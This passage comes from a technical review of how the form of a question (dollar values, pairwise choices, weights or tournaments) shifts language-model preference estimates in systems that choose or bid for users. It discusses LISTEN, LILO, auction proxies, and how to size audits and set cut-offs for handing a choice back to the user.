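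The main risk is that the training changes how the model answers dollar questions, so the corrections don't apply to the original model. Researchers could partly check this by training copies in different ways and seeing whether the percentages stay the same.

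## What question form does to systems that choose for someone

A system that chooses for someone usually takes the user's description of what they want, queries a model about some of the options, turns the answers into a utility for each option, and picks the option with the highest utility. The form of the question affects the model's answers, but its influence is hard to detect once each option has a single utility, because the resulting ranking contains no contradictions even if the answers did.

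In the invented flight example, the record of a booking based on item queries does not show that the model would have favoured the other flight in an offer-pair query.

Longer lists add another problem, because the option with the highest estimate is often one the model has overvalued. Suppose the best of ten flights would leave the user $60 better off and each of the others $45 better off. If the model values the best flight correctly but overvalues any of the other nine by $20, the program books the wrong one.

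### LISTEN: weights or tournaments

Jovine and colleagues, who also carried out the dollar audit, built two versions of a selection system called LISTEN. Neither asks for dollar values.

In LISTEN-U, the model gives a weight for each attribute. To score each option, the program rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. The model then sees the top-scoring option in full, including text that the formula ignores, and tries to improve the weights. In LISTEN-T, the model chooses between options instead of giving weights. In the main tests, it picked the best option from a random batch of up to 32 in each of 24 calls, then picked from the 24 winners in a final call.

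The researchers tested both versions on exam timetables, headphones and two flight searches. For each, an experienced person described their preferences in writing and ranked 11 to 16 of the most relevant options. LISTEN-U did best where a weighted sum fit the person's ranking well, while LISTEN-T performed well across more of the tests. To measure this fit, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top-scoring option was on the person's list. This happened 34% of the time for one flight search but only 0.15% for the timetables.

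Weighted sums handle strict requirements poorly. If a student needs headphones that last at least 30 hours, a positive weight on battery life keeps raising the score for hours beyond 30, and a pair that lasts 20 hours can still score highest if its price is low enough.

When the researchers replaced the headphone description with one that had no strict requirements, LISTEN-U improved significantly and LISTEN-T stayed about the same. But in the new description, the student also doesn't care about price and likes heavier headphones. Random weights reached the student's list 24% of the time, up from 5.5%, so LISTEN-U may have improved partly because the list was easier to reach.

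LISTEN doesn't isolate the effect of the question, because LISTEN-U scores every option but leaves out the text, while LISTEN-T lets the model read the text but covers only the options in its batches. Any one of the 4,938 timetables has about a 14% chance of appearing in a batch, so LISTEN-T's tournament usually leaves out the expert's favourite. A cleaner test would apply the same formula to the same options twice, once with weights the model states and once with weights estimated from its choices.

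A good pick also doesn't prove that the model used the user's description. Removing the description from the prompt generally made Llama 3.3 70B do worse, but it made no clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in most tests.

### LILO: comparisons or scores

Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, study a system that proposes designs, such as the dimensions of a car's structure, and improves them over several rounds. The user comments on the results in ordinary language. A language model turns the comments into preferences between pairs of results, and a statistical model estimates the utility behind them:

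P(y preferred to z) = Φ((g(y) − g(z))/(√2 λ))

Here g is the user's utility, λ is the amount of noise in the answers, and Φ converts the scaled gap in utility into a probability using the normal distribution. If the gap equals √2 λ, the better result should be chosen 84% of the time. The formula allows for occasional wrong answers, but it can't correct a model that consistently favours the wrong kind of result.

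The researchers tested whether it was better to ask the language model to compare results or to score each one from 0 to 1. Averaged over ten test problems, comparisons led to better designs and were better at identifying the best design already tried.

As Ford and colleagues point out, this comparison also changed the response scale, the statistical model and the designs that the system went on to try. The language model was also asked to do different things: in the comparison prompt, to say which of two results the user would prefer, and in the scoring prompt, to say how likely the user was to be satisfied with each result, giving all the scores in one reply. A user could be 95% likely to be satisfied with either of two designs and still clearly prefer one. The system also collected up to 64 comparisons per round, but one score per result.

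LILO as a whole works better with comparisons, but the experiment can't show how much of that advantage comes from the question form. Also, a second language model simulated the user, and it had a written description of the true utility.

### Proxies that bid in auctions

Some auctions sell several goods at once and let people bid on bundles. A proxy, a program that bids for someone, can learn what they want with two kinds of question. In a value query, the proxy asks what a bundle is worth, as in an item query. In a demand query, it states prices and asks which bundle the person would buy, so this is a choice query.

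*Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) explains that demand queries are more powerful than value queries. A program can answer a value query with a manageable number of demand queries, but for many kinds of valuation the reverse isn't possible. For example, if a single item is worth between $0 and $64, six decisions to buy or not are enough to find its value to within a dollar, because each one halves the range. This assumes that both kinds of answer come from the same valuation. If the form of the question changes the answer, the six decisions may give a different value from the one the model states.

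*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* measures how many exchanges with the bidder a proxy needs before the auction achieves 75% of the greatest possible total value. A proxy with a standard learning algorithm needed about ten. A proxy with a language model needed four, using the same two kinds of question but also estimating the values of bundles the questions hadn't covered. Adding one open question in ordinary language reduced this to two.

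These results show the benefit of inference and open questions. They can't show what happens when value and demand answers conflict, because the bidders were simulated and each bidder's answers to both kinds of question came from the same table of values.

If a model's answers to value and demand queries really conflict, such an auction could get stuck. Suppose the model answers a value query by putting a scooter's worth to the user at $50, and the auction sets the price at $50. The user should be willing to accept, but the model answers the demand query as if the scooter were worth only $40 and declines. When the auction then requests a revised bid, the model answers the value query with $50 again, so the bid doesn't change. The auction is guaranteed to find the best allocation only if each revised bid contains new information.

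*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) has language models either submit one sealed bid or decide whether to stay in as the price rises. The prompt includes what the item is worth to each bidder, so the experiment concerns bidding strategy and can't show whether the form of the question changes the valuation.

Some evidence suggests that instructions to a bidder can affect an auction's revenue. In *Beyond Independent Values* (2026), language models bid as advertisers after reading a conversation and a signal about demand. The bids of two brands had a correlation of 0.78 when the prompt had the models judge the conversation, but only 0.06 when it had them calculate, and the calculated bids clustered near zero. With the calculated bids, an auction designed to exploit correlation still earned 2.5% more than one that assumed independent values, but less than one with a well-tuned minimum price. The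 best design for the seller therefore depended partly on how the models arrived at their bids.

### Choosing and combining question forms

One safeguard is to phrase the question in the form closest to the decision. A program choosing between two priced offers can ask which one the user would prefer, and a program that has to bid can ask for a maximum. The program then needs fewer assumptions to turn the answer into an action. LILO's results and the tests of GPT-5 as a judge of text are consistent with this advice, but nobody seems to have tested whether it helps a shopping program pick what users want.

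Comparisons can also fail to produce a clear winner. If a model's preferences among three options are circular, the last one to enter a knockout tournament wins. LISTEN-T avoids this by showing all the finalists together, although the model may then favour options in certain positions in the list.

Swapping the order of the options is better tested. Earlier experiments with hotel rooms used it to identify models that always chose the first room, and merging verdicts from both orders made models that judge text less likely to produce circular preferences. For an offer-pair query, a swap should reverse the sign of the answer. Suppose the model gives −$15 in one order and +$25 in the other. If it adds the same bias to both answers, half their difference is the corrected estimate, (−15 − 25)/2 = −$20, and half their sum is the bias, $5. Ford and colleagues don't report such a test. A swap also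 can't reveal a conflict between offer-pair and item queries.

A program can also estimate one set of utilities from several kinds of answer. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, tested a version of this for assigning university courses. Simulated students first gave numerical values for courses, making mistakes at rates matched to a laboratory study. A language model then read a description of each student's preferences and compared timetables, and the program used these answers to retrain its estimate of the student's utility. This raised the value of the assigned timetables by 19.3%, and students preferred the new timetable in 74% of cases.

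The training method tolerates some wrong comparisons. In the paper's analysis, the student's true utility still gives the best fit as long as the model is right more than half the time, and every model tested was right more than 71% of the time. But a model with that overall accuracy can still be consistently biased. If it is usually wrong about one kind of timetable, the program will learn the wrong preference for that kind.

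The gain also doesn't show that combining question forms resolves the differences between their answers. The descriptions were based on the students' true utilities, without the mistakes in their numerical reports, so the comparisons added correct information that the program didn't have. In the dollar audit, by contrast, both forms start from the same short description.

Averaging the two forms is simpler, but it doesn't show that the result is right. In the flight example, the average of +$10 and −$15 is −$2.50, which favours the slower flight. If the item queries are correct, averaging turns a correct choice into a wrong one. If both forms overstate the faster flight's advantage by $30, so does their average. Averaging helps most when errors tend to cancel, and a developer can't tell whether they do from the model's answers alone.

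### Treating disagreement as uncertainty

A program can use disagreement between a model's answers to decide when to ask the user, instead of averaging the answers. The closest test of this used factual questions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran language-model agents repeatedly on 200 questions and accepted an answer only when three runs agreed. The agents then answered 54% to 62% of the questions with 87% to 88% accuracy, 6 to 14 percentage points higher than with a single run.

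That method repeats one form, so it can miss an error that the form produces every time. A shopping program would need to compare different forms. The following rule is an illustration that nobody has tested:

1. Use both item queries and offer-pair queries on options similar to those the program will choose between, and measure how far the results typically differ.
2. For a new choice, estimate how much better one offer is than the other.
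3. If the estimate is small compared with the typical disagreement, return the choice to the user. If it is much larger, proceed.

Suppose the typical disagreement is $25. The program returns the choice to the user if two offers differ by $10, but makes the choice itself if they differ by $120.

The rule needs a cut-off between these cases, and $25 would be too low because many disagreements are larger than that. If the disagreements follow a bell curve centred on zero and average $25 in size, 95% of them are smaller than about $61. A cautious developer might therefore return any choice where the offers differ by less than $60.

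The cut-off has to be based on similar options. In the audit, every model's overall error on hotels was above $100, so a $120 difference between two hotel offers would be a much weaker reason to proceed than the same difference between two flights.

The rule also interrupts the user. Mistakes on close choices often do little harm, so for a $10 difference, a user may prefer an occasional wrong booking to frequent interruptions. Returning the choice to the user makes more sense when the purchase is hard to reverse or the program makes many similar purchases. The rule doesn't catch an error that both forms share, because their answers then agree.

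### Checking against the user's own answers

Ford and colleagues recommend checking a model's judgments against real human ones where possible. This check is the only safeguard here that can reveal an error shared by every question form.

LISTEN's tests included such a check, though they used one person's ranking per domain and no dollar values. The tests also show why the answers have to come from the actual user. When Jovine and colleagues gave the same descriptions to other people, many chose options that weren't on the original person's list. Each test had only four such attempts, but they suggest that a description can leave much of what a person wants unclear, even to a human reader.

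A developer can save the user's time by asking only about pairs where the two forms favour different offers. Suppose there are ten such pairs and the user agrees with the offer-pair queries on eight. If neither form were better, the user would agree with the offer-pair queries on eight or more pairs about 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence for using offer-pair queries with this user, though not with others.

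Explanations may be more useful than choices. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' experiments, one message in ordinary language could be more useful than 8 to 16 exact comparisons, especially in the early rounds. But real users may give less informative messages than a simulated user that has a description of its own utility.

### How many calls an audit needs

Ford and colleagues suggest that developers repeat the audit on their own options and consider choosing a more self-consistent model. Qwen's noisy answers showed that the size of the disagreement is a better guide than the number of failed tests.

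A full audit of n offers with different items has n item queries and n(n − 1)/2 offer-pair queries. The table is based on 15 calls per query, as in the original audit, and one preference description.

| Offers | Item queries | Offer-pair queries | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 90 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 225 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 825 |

With five offers, asking every offer-pair query in both orders raises the total number of queries from 225 to 375. Testing three preference descriptions as well raises it to 1,125.

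Fifteen calls may not be enough. If every answer has a standard deviation of σ, comparing an offer-pair answer with two item answers to within a standard error of E takes

n = 3σ²/E²

calls per query. For a standard error of $10, that is 12 calls if the standard deviation is $20 and 108 if it is $60. At 108 calls per query, a full audit of five offers takes 1,620 calls, so it makes sense to run a small pilot first to measure how much the answers vary.
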